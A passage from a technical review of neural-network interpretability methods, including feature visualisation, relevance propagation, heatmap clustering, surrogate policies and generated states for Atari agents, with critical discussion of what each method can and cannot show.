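One reply to these criticisms is that optimised images were meant only to suggest ideas about a network. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend the pictures for exploration and generating hypotheses, but advise against using them as confirmation. Olah and colleagues had already written in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The baseball test on the grey whale, for example, tested a hypothesis that came from such a picture.

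Suppose a picture suggests that a unit responds to fur. The researcher can test this hypothesis on photographs they have not yet examined. If it is correct, a fur coat should activate the unit even when there is no animal, and a dog should activate it less when its fur is edited into smooth skin. The test should include photographs that activate the unit only moderately, because the hypothesis may hold only for those that activate it most strongly. It also needs a control, such as an equally large edit to the background, since almost any edit might lower the activation.

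Success would confirm what the unit detects. To find out whether the classifier relies on it, the researcher could hold the unit at its average activation and count how many of the classifier's answers change over a large set of photographs. A claim about a strategy depends on this further test, which neither the picture nor the studies of human predictions can replace.

### Newer networks and other kinds of picture

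More recent work often studies directions instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, chosen from several thousand. Researchers hope each direction, or feature, stands for a single idea. Colin and colleagues used this technique on six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks.

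The researchers dropped the choice between two photographs so that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants saw an optimised image made with MACO, nine dataset examples, and heat maps showing where the feature was active in those examples. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

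Scores on the clicking task ranged from 0 to 100, with chance at 50. The supervised model that matched the foundation models in size scored 86, while CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. The supervised model also did better than all four on the written descriptions. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked.

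Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's ability and its interpretability are unrelated, because they found no significant correlation between the two. They tested six models, which is too few to establish this, and even a correlation of −0.77 fell short of significance. They did find that people understood features better when the features were active in small, well-defined regions. The study does not show how much the optimised images contributed, because every participant saw them together with photographs and heat maps.

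When several searches produce different pictures, a researcher also has to decide which one to show. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied activation maximisation to a network that predicts brain activity from video. They ran five searches for each of seven brain regions. For a region that responds to faces, all five pictures contained facial features, but the one with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like. They judged this by eye, and the network is quite different from a classifier, but the result fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that recognisable pictures do not activate a unit more strongly.

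Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative pictures by eye. But someone who expects a face will choose the clearest face, so the picture partly reflects that expectation. In their figure, they replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had produced. Showing every run, as they did for the other regions, gives readers a better idea of what the search typically finds.

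A different approach is to avoid extremes and show what happens to a real photograph when one feature becomes weaker or stronger. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, do this by changing the network's activations. Let h be the list of activations at one position in the image, z the strength of the feature there, and w its direction. The new list is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

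Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. A decoder, a network trained to turn activations back into images, then turns the result into an image. Comparing the images can distinguish two features that are active at the same places in the same photographs, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density.

Gu and colleagues tested these explanations on a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, instead of on people. They gave the model evidence about a feature and asked it which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the model's accuracy for DINOv3 features on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet, a general image collection.

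| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Dataset examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Dataset examples and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Dataset examples and photographs with low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

For birds, the edited images raised accuracy by about two points, while photographs with low activation raised it by almost seven. On ImageNet, the edited images made the model's predictions worse. The edited images seem most useful where categories differ in fine detail, but even there, contrasting photographs with each other helps more. Like other generators, the decoder may add details of its own. The results also do not show whether the edited images would help people.

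### An extreme is not a typical decision

Most inputs that a strategy covers activate a unit far below its maximum. Bladon and Bent's optimised face had about four times the predicted activation of the one face photograph they tried. A picture so far outside the normal range can give a wrong impression of which cues matter in ordinary use.

Suppose a classifier's score for "boat" is the sum of the outputs of two units, one for hulls and one for water. The hull unit can reach 10, but it reaches only 2 in most photographs because the boat is small or partly out of view. The water unit can reach only 3, but it does so in almost every photograph of a boat. An image optimised for "boat" gets 10 of its 13 points from the hull unit, which suggests that the classifier recognises boats by their shape.

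In a typical photograph, however, water supplies 3 of the 5 points. The classifier would score an empty sea higher than a boat on a trailer. A better picture of the maximum would not reveal this, because the maximum consists mostly of hulls. To discover that the classifier relies on water, someone would have to measure how much each cue contributes to its decisions on many ordinary photographs.

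## A horse classifier and Atari players: grouping many decisions into strategies

Some classifiers recognise boats by the water around them. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied one that relied on water at the bottom of the photograph. If a boat hid part of the water, its pixels often counted against the label "boat". The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". To find such strategies, they scored how much each pixel contributed to the decision for every test photograph of a class, then sorted the resulting heatmaps into groups.

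This classifier was a Fisher vector model, not a deep network. Models of this older type summarise small patches of an image statistically and then compute a weighted sum. For comparison, the researchers took a deep network that had been trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the same 20 kinds of object. They tested both models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark, and measured average precision, which for horses is high when a model ranks photographs that contain a horse above those that do not. The older model scored 80.5% on horses and the network 81.6%, so there was no sign in the scores that the two recognised horses differently.

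### A source tag that meant "horse"

For the deep network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector model, they often highlighted the lower left corner, where some of the photographs carried a source tag. The tagged pictures came from one online collection of horse photographs and made up about a fifth of the horse images. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

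Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified it as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. In unedited photographs, the Fisher vector model also detected a much larger share of the horses when the tag was present, but the deep network did not.

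The edits show that the tag can change an answer, and the comparison shows that it matters across many ordinary photographs. The tag cannot be the whole explanation, though, since about four-fifths of the horse photographs had none. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, where the model relied on the hurdles.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one model learned this shortcut. The Fisher vector model computes separate numbers for different regions of the image, so it can easily learn to associate something in the bottom left with horses. The deep network had already been trained on a larger and more varied set of images, including zebras and sorrel horses. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate them because the models differed in both design and training data.

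### Dividing an output among the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, a form of attribution. It starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and the weight from i to j is wᵢⱼ, then i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. The relevance of i is

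Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where k runs over all the neurons that feed into j. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the pixels add up to the output.

Take a network with two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 2

h₂ = 2x₂ = 4

f = 3h₁ + h₂ = 10

h₁ contributed 6 of the output's 10 points, and h₂ contributed 4. The two pixels contributed equally to h₁, so each receives 3 of its 6 points. All of h₂ came from x₂, so x₂ also receives h₂'s 4 points. The relevance is therefore 3 for x₁ and 7 for x₂.

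The gradient of f is 3 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, so by that measure the pixels look almost equally important. A gradient measures only how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel, whereas LRP divides the output itself among the pixels. In this example, a pixel's relevance is its gradient multiplied by its value.

The basic rule produces huge scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Researchers therefore use variants. For the Atari agents, Lapuschkin and colleagues counted only positive contributions. They used a different rule at the lowest layer, because a black pixel has the value zero and would otherwise never receive any relevance. These choices are reasonable, but they affect the heatmap, and there is no independent measure of "true" relevance to check them against.

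### From heatmaps to groups

Someone who inspects heatmaps one at a time can easily miss a cue that matters in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

1. Compute a heatmap for each photograph of a class.
2. Shrink every heatmap to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that most resemble it.
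4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many groups there are and to assign each heatmap to one.
5. Look at the heatmaps and photographs in each group and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step is spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for each pair of linked heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. Let D be a table with each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W.

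Suppose there are four heatmaps. The first two highlight the tag and are linked only to each other, and the last two highlight a rider and are linked only to each other. The rows of L are then (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1).

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers v, not all zero, that L only rescales, so that Lv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying L by (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) gives all zeros, so both lists have eigenvalue 0. These two zero eigenvalues mean that there are two separate groups. The other two eigenvectors, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), have eigenvalue 2.

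This works in general because

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², where the sum runs over all links

The sum is zero only if v has the same value at both ends of every link. The value must then be constant within a group but can differ between groups, so there is one independent solution for each group.

Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the second and third heatmaps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. When groups overlap heavily, the gap disappears and choosing the number of groups requires judgement.

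The method found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one the hurdles, and two the source tag. The tag formed two groups because its position differed between portrait and landscape photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues count four strategies, but three seems a better description. The method compares where relevance lies, so it can split one cue into two groups, and it would probably work poorly for a cue that could appear anywhere in the picture.

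The deep network's heatmaps for horses formed a single group. For comparison, the researchers also clustered the photographs themselves. This sorted them by colour and composition but did not isolate the tag, so the heatmaps did add information. SpRAy groups whole decisions, whereas an activation atlas averages activations from single positions.

### Aeroplanes and a strip of sky

Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through the deep network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without finding a problem. SpRAy then picked out "aeroplane" as a class with unusually distinct groups of heatmaps. In one small group, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image.

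The network accepted only square images, so the researchers filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Photographs of aeroplanes in flight usually have plain sky at the edges, so this produced smooth blue strips. The network learned to treat these strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

The heatmaps showed where the cue was, but not whether its colour or its smoothness mattered, so the researchers filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it least. In photographs without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. Colour and smoothness therefore both contributed.

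This is the paper's best evidence that grouping can reveal a shortcut in a deep network, because careful inspection had missed the shortcut and the experiments confirmed it. But the effect was limited, since for most aeroplanes the network relied mainly on the aeroplane itself.

Later work uses explanation methods to debug models as well as diagnose them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) addresses datasets of millions of examples, where artefacts can easily go unnoticed. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, describes Class Artifact Compensation, a method that reduces a trained model's reliance on such artefacts.

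### The Pinball player that nudged the table

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to agents trained with DeepMind's DQN method. For each game screen, they divided the highest Q-value among the pixels.

In Video Pinball, a player normally uses flippers to keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. The player can also nudge the table, though the game penalises too much nudging as a "tilt". The agent scored better than human players without using the flippers. It nudged the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. It then moved the ball to a pipe at the top left and passed it through repeatedly for points.

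The heatmaps changed as the agent played. At first they highlighted the ball, the right-hand pipe and the icons that count the ball's passes. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to the left-hand pipe. The flippers received no relevance. When the researchers applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of play, the main groups of heatmaps corresponded to the stages of this routine. The agent spent roughly 30% of the time on the first stage and 50% on the second.

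A recording of the game and a log of the agent's actions would already show most of this. The heatmaps also suggest which parts of the screen the agent relies on, such as the icons, which it may use to keep count. Changing the icons after two passes would be a good test. If the agent uses them to count, it should move to the left-hand pipe too early or too late.

### Breakout: when the tunnel becomes relevant

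For Breakout, the researchers followed six agents through training and saved each one 200 times. They showed all the saved versions the same screens, taken from a game played by a fully trained agent, and measured

r = (relevance on the object / relevance on the whole screen) × (area of the screen / area of the object)

An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 5% of the relevance has r = 5. Using the same screens throughout matters because an agent early in training would rarely reach a screen with a tunnel by itself.

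The ball became relevant first, before the agents could play well, and the paddle followed. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after about 40 to 50 of the 200 training stages and levelled off around the 80th. A smaller network learned to follow the ball and returned it about three times out of four, but the tunnel gained little relevance.

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the heatmaps make it evident that the agent "purposely wants to build a tunnel", but this goes beyond their evidence. They note that the Q-values of the different actions are usually very close together. Suppose moving left has a Q-value of 20.1 and moving right has 20.0. A heatmap that divides up the 20.1 mostly shows why the situation is promising, which is true for both actions, and shows little about why the agent goes left. Dividing up the difference of 0.1 would come closer to explaining the choice.

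The result also depends on the attribution method. When the researchers used gradients on the same agents, the tunnel received no relevance at any stage of training. They argue that LRP is better suited here because it accounts for the present output. This is a fair argument, but the tunnel's growing relevance still appears with only one of the two methods.

One failure shows how narrow the agent's competence was. If it lost the ball late in a game with the paddle at the edge of the screen, it sometimes kept choosing to move right. The paddle could go no further, so the screen stayed the same and the agent repeated its choice indefinitely unless a random action restarted the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen too few such screens in training. A researcher looking at heatmaps from successful play would not have predicted this failure.

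### Maps of an agent's internal states

Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor grouped a network's activations instead of heatmaps in *Graying the Black Box* (2016), which studied DQN agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations over many game states and used the t-SNE algorithm to lay them out on a flat map, much as in an activation atlas. They then coloured the map by the agent's value estimates and by features of each game, and followed how play moved between regions.

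In Breakout, they identified a policy with two parts. The agent first opens a tunnel on the left, then keeps the ball above the bricks as long as possible. Some regions of the map contained states in which the agent was digging the tunnel, and play tended to stay in those regions until the tunnel was open. Because the map includes movement between states, it can describe a course of play better than a heatmap of one screen can.

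The method takes a lot of manual work. Someone has to choose the features that colour the map, look at the states in each region and interpret what the region means, then repeat this for every new game. The maps are also unstable, since t-SNE can arrange the same data differently if its settings or random starting point change. Even a stable region shows only that the network represents certain states similarly, not which features of those states determine the agent's action.

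### Does the story survive a change to the game?

Researchers have often used heatmaps to explain agents' behaviour without testing the explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed such claims in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found experimental support for only 7% of the claims, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

They also tested the explanation of the Breakout tunnel. If a heatmap highlights the tunnel because the agent recognises it as an opportunity, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. They mirrored the wall of bricks, which put the tunnel on the other side but left the rules unchanged. The pattern of relevance around the tunnel did not carry over to the mirrored screen. This held for three kinds of heatmap, not including LRP.

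The result is evidence against the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels and aims for them. The agent may still have learned a narrower strategy of exploiting a tunnel only where it usually digs one. Determining whether it has this narrower strategy or none would require examining its behaviour, particularly where it sends the ball after the change.

In *Attention Trajectories*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues combined heatmaps with behavioural tests of this kind. They added up the relevance on each object and tracked the total through training in four Atari games. They compared DQN and its variant QR-DQN, which estimate Q-values, with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy and a value directly. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance for DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% for A2C and PPO.

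This difference predicted how the agents would respond when the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall above it, which had received little relevance, had no measurable effect on any agent. Three other attribution methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. These results are much stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, though they show that an agent depends on the bricks' appearance, not what it plans to do with them.

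A second experiment came closer to testing what agents pursue. The researchers built two versions of Pong with a second ball, which earned the agent a reward in only one of them. They set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly chose the ball that had received more relevance, even when the balls swapped colours. Those trained with the unrewarded second ball still went for it sometimes, which matched the relevance it continued to receive.

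The trials show that relevance can predict an agent's choices, including a habit its designers did not intend. Relevance may not identify the cause of those choices, however, because the reward shaped both the heatmaps and the behaviour. The method also requires researchers to label the objects in advance, so they could not have used it to find a cue like the source tag unless someone had already thought to label it.

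### Fitting a simpler policy to the agent's choices

A surrogate policy is a simple model that imitates a trained agent. If it imitates the agent well and people can read it, they can study it in place of the network. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes for each agent and fitted three kinds of surrogate to its actions.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the largest sum. Linear regression computes one number and rounds it to the nearest action number, so 6.76 means action 7. This makes little sense because the actions are numbered arbitrarily.

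Qian and colleagues measured how often a surrogate chose the same action as the agent, and how much reward it earned when playing by itself. The table gives this reward as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
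| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out A2C because the A2C agent took the same action at every step in both Atari games. Any surrogate could copy it perfectly, so the comparison would be meaningless.

A surrogate can match the agent's actions more often than another surrogate and still earn less reward. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, which must land a spacecraft, the tree chose the agent's action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half of the agent's reward, and logistic regression earned almost twice as much. A few wrong actions just before touchdown can ruin a landing, while many wrong actions high above the ground may not matter. Each mistake also changes the states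 that follow, so the surrogate can end up in situations the agent never faced.

Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure and agreement as secondary, which is sensible if the goal is to replace the agent with a simpler one. Agreement is more relevant for understanding what the agent learned, because a surrogate that earns twice the agent's reward must be playing differently. But the agreement measure should give more weight to states where the choice of action matters.

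The surrogates also vary in readability. In LunarLander, the inputs are physical quantities. One path through the PPO agent's tree leads to firing the main engine when the craft is falling and not rotating anticlockwise too fast. In the Atari games, the inputs are 16 features computed by a neural network. A rule such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" is precise, but nobody knows what feature 13 stands for. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also cut the printed trees to three levels to make them readable, but the scores come from the full trees.

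Their study with 50 participants tested whether people could work out which action the Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose. This measured how well people could follow the tree, not whether they understood the original agent.

A surrogate is also only as informative as the states used to fit it, which all come from the agent's own games. To learn how the agent would act in other situations, researchers need states it does not reach by itself.

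## Atari agents: generating states an agent rates as good, bad or critical

Researchers who need states that an agent never reaches can try to generate them, and activation maximisation seems well suited to this. If maximising the Q-value for "left" produced something like a game screen, the screen would show a situation in which the agent rates moving left very highly.

### The first optimised images for agents

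*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released trained agents for 55 Atari games and connected them to a popular library for making optimised images. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers could not interpret the images for a DQN agent's Q-values. Rainbow, a more elaborate relative of DQN, outputs probabilities for different levels of future reward. An image that maximised the probability of a low future reward was somewhat clearer and showed traces of the submarine's position and the seabed.

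Neither image shows how the agent plays. Real screens were more useful, at least for understanding hidden units. While watching a third agent's activations during play, Such and colleagues noticed a unit that seemed to respond to submarines, and the patches of screen that activated it most did contain submarines. They suggested that a generative model of Atari frames might improve the optimised images.

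In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues tried the method on agents that steer simulated robot arms towards a red target. Some images for the second layer resembled the target. The images for the policy and value outputs had some overall structure, but the researchers called them "largely uninterpretable". The agents also use a hidden state and, in some cases, the positions of the arm's joints, but the researchers set both to zero, so the images could show only the visual part of a decision.

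One first-layer unit produced an almost black image, as if it responded to nothing in particular. Removing it reduced the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%, so an uninformative image doesn't mean that a unit is unimportant.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried the usual remedies on a DQN agent: smoothness penalties, blurring, and random shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping. Every version of the search produced an image that strongly activated the chosen output but looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the agent's features are not complex enough to reconstruct a meaningful screen. An agent can play Pong from little more than the positions of the ball and paddles, so its network may encode almost nothing about the rest of the screen.

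That is plausible, but the remedies may also have contributed to the failure, since they suit photographs better than game screens. Blurring, for example, can erase a ball that covers only a few pixels. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Activation maximisation later also failed on an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun.

### A generator for game screens

Rupprecht and colleagues therefore used a second network to generate the screens, as Nguyen and colleagues had done for classifiers. Rupprecht's network was a variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the picture from that list. After training, the decoder works well on lists that came from real pictures, but a list chosen at random may produce nonsense.

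A variational autoencoder reduces this problem by adding random noise to the encoder's output. For each number in the list, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder receives μ + σz, where z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The draw differs each time, so the decoder has to learn to turn similar lists into similar pictures.

The researchers recorded 10,000 frames of the agent's play, in which it acted at random 10% of the time for variety. They used latent vectors of 100 numbers and trained the generator for about four hours. Training minimised a sum of three terms:

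L(s) = Lₚ(s) + ηLₐ(s) + λKL(s)

with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001.

The reconstruction term Lₚ compares the original screen s with its reconstruction ŝ:

Lₚ(s) = Σ wᵢ(ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ is pixel i's share of the total saliency, which the researchers calculated from the gradient of the agent's output. Suppose a screen has 7,056 pixels, four of which show a ball. The reconstruction leaves out the ball, an error of 1 at each of its pixels, and is off by 0.05 at every other pixel. Without weights, the ball contributes 4 to the total squared error and the background about 17.6, so training would mostly improve the background. With weights, if the ball has 30% of the saliency, it contributes 0.3 and the background 0.00175.

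The agreement term Lₐ is the squared difference between the agent's outputs on the real screen s and on its reconstruction ŝ. If the Q-values are (2, 5, 1) on s and (2, 3, 1) on ŝ, Lₐ is 4. This term discourages reconstructions that look right to a person but change the agent's outputs.

The last term, KL, keeps the encoder's ranges close to the standard bell curve. For one number in the list, it is

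½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1. Keeping the ranges together means that a random draw from the bell curve should decode to a plausible screen, which gives the later search somewhere sensible to start.

### Three kinds of state

As with Nguyen and colleagues' generator, the search changes only the latent vector. It starts from a random vector and adjusts it using the gradient computed back through the agent and the decoder. A penalty of the same form as the KL term keeps the vector near the bell curve, since the decoder was trained on few vectors from elsewhere.

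Rupprecht and colleagues could choose any target that depends on the agent's outputs. The simplest is a high Q-value for one action. Other targets use all the Q-values at once, by means of a soft maximum:

softmax value = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

The soft maximum is an average in which larger Q-values count for more, and it approaches the true maximum as the sharpness β increases. For the Q-values (2, 5, 1) with β = 1, the weights are about 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, so the average is 759.6 / 158.5 = 4.79. Replacing β with −β gives a soft minimum, which is 1.32 here. The gap between the two is 3.47.

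| State the researcher wants | What the search does | Starting value for (2, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: even the best action has a low Q-value | Lowers the soft maximum | 4.79 |
| Good: even the worst action has a high Q-value | Raises the soft minimum | 1.32 |
| Critical: one action is much better than another | Raises the gap | 3.47 |

The paper describes the search as a minimisation throughout. The printed formula for bad states matches this, but the formulas for good and critical states need a minus sign in front. Without it, the search would lower the soft minimum for good states and shrink the gap for critical states.

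A good state need not be critical. With Q-values of (20, 20.1, 20), the soft minimum is about 20 and the gap is almost zero, because the agent expects to do well whatever it chooses. "Good" and "bad" refer only to the agent's estimates, so a dangerous situation will not appear as a bad state if the agent has never learned that it is dangerous.

### An oxygen meter and distracted pedestrians

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens that maximised the Q-value of each action in turn, and many showed a low oxygen meter. Low oxygen would make sense for "up", but it also appeared for every other action. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. They then watched the agent play several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions.

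The games confirm that the agent had this flaw, but the generated screens alone were weaker evidence. An agent that often suffocates produces many training frames with little oxygen, so the generator may draw low oxygen meters even without optimisation. Comparing the optimised screens with unoptimised ones from the same generator would have shown whether optimisation made low meters more common.

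The interpretation also depends on the target, the quantity that the search maximises. For an agent trained with another algorithm, ACKTR, the researchers generated critical states in Seaquest and again found low oxygen. This time they took it as a sign that the agent distinguished between surviving and suffocating. Both readings are reasonable given their targets, but a person who saw only the pictures could not tell the two agents apart.

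Rupprecht and colleagues say that someone could have found the flaw by looking through the 10,000 training frames, but that checking a handful of generated screens is much easier. They are right, but counting the causes of death over a few games would have been even easier.

They also built a driving simulator and trained an agent to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians. When they searched for states in which the agent would brake, cars and people appeared prominently, but so did an empty road, which suggested that the agent sometimes braked unnecessarily.

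The researchers also trained a driving agent among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They generated 16 states with a low expected reward. The images showed traffic lights, other cars and junctions, but never the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision was. When they moved it to a version of the simulator in which people crossed while looking at their phones, the agent ran pedestrians over.

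The prediction was correct, but the pedestrian may have been missing for another reason. The generator learned from the same careful pedestrians as the agent, so it may have been unable to draw someone in front of the car. In that case, the pictures would have looked the same even if the agent rated collisions as very bad. Placing a person in the car's path and reading the agent's value estimate would have tested the agent directly. The researchers had also deliberately left this danger out of the training environment, so the experiment does not show that the method would reveal a gap nobody suspected.

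### What the generator loses and adds

To check how much the generator preserves, Rupprecht and colleagues made agents play while seeing only its reconstructions of the real frames. If the reconstructions contained everything an agent needed, its score would stay the same. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
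| Reconstructions from a plain variational autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions with saliency weights only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The extra terms matter in Pong because a plain autoencoder mostly ignores the tiny ball, and the agent loses when it can't see the ball. With the full method, the agent regains its original score. In Q*bert, though, the agent scored less than half as much with the full method as with real frames, so the generator must have lost or distorted something important. The generated states could not correctly show a strategy that depends on that information. The test also covers only reconstructions of real frames, but the search may reach parts of the latent space where the decoder is less accurate.

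The generator drew reasonable screens for Montezuma's Revenge even though the DQN agent had learned no meaningful policy for the game. The clarity of a generated screen therefore comes largely from the generator and does not show that the agent has a clear strategy.

Rupprecht and colleagues wanted the method to produce situations that were not in the training frames. They compared each generated sample with the most similar training frame and counted a pixel as different if its value differed by at least 25%. Of the samples, 73% differed in more than a fifth of their pixels, and 16% in more than three-tenths. The generator was clearly not just copying frames, but the count doesn't show that the new situations could occur, because a blurred or impossible screen would also have many different pixels. In Seaquest, the training frame with the most similar target score showed the submarine in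 a similar situation, but with the enemies in different places.

An agent's value estimates may also be wrong in novel states. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) found that value predictions were highly unreliable when familiar elements appeared in combinations the agent had not met in training. The predictions were sometimes close to the values for familiar states, as if the agent had memorised those values. A search for extreme Q-values may well end up at such errors. They can help show where an agent could fail, but an error on a screen that never occurs is little evidence of how the agent normally plays.

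### Newer generators

Later methods often start from a real screen and change it until the agent chooses a different action. These counterfactual states are easier to interpret than screens generated from scratch, because a person can compare them with the originals. Saulières found only five such methods for agents.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) sorted an agent's screens by the action it chose and trained a generator to convert screens from one group to another with as few changes as possible. In one example, Ms. Pac-Man did not take the shortest route to a pill. She took it in the altered screen, which had no ghost, so the ghost probably caused the detour. An earlier method by Olson and colleagues had helped people spot a faulty Space Invaders agent that could not see one type of object. That object never changed in the altered screens, which suggested that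 it did not affect the agent's choice.

In a harder task, Huber and colleagues asked participants what each of three Pac-Man agents was pursuing. They had trained each agent with a different reward: one for the game's usual points, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants did best with the new method's pictures, but the pictures did not help them judge the agents' abilities when choosing the right one for a given purpose.

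*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) applied the idea to an agent doing household tasks. When the agent did something unexpected, a generator showed how the agent's surroundings would have had to look for it to take the action the user wanted. This helped people without AI training understand why the agent had failed.

Diffusion models have since become the standard way to generate such pictures for image classifiers. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that this is because variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, and the adversarial networks that Huber and colleagues used are often unstable to train. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME, the first such diffusion method, uses the gradient of the classifier's output to steer the removal of noise. DiME produces realistic pictures but needs a lot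 of computation.

Diffusion models might also suit Atari, where blur in a generated screen can remove an essential object. The closest work on agents, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), appears to have a different purpose. It steers a diffusion model with the agent's own Q-values to find altered screens that mislead the agent into poor actions. Reversing the sign or changing the target would let this method generate good or critical states. Sharper images still would not show which details the agent's estimate depends on, and people might be less inclined to check a convincing screen.

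### Choosing real moments instead

A simpler way to find critical states is to look for them in the agent's own games. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, scored the importance of each state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is 4 for the Q-values (2, 5, 1). This is nearly the same quantity that Rupprecht and colleagues maximised for critical states, but HIGHLIGHTS uses it to select states instead of making them. The program watched 50 games and kept the five most important moments, each as a clip of 40 states, with a minimum interval between clips. A second version made the selection more varied by comparing each new moment with the most similar clip already chosen.

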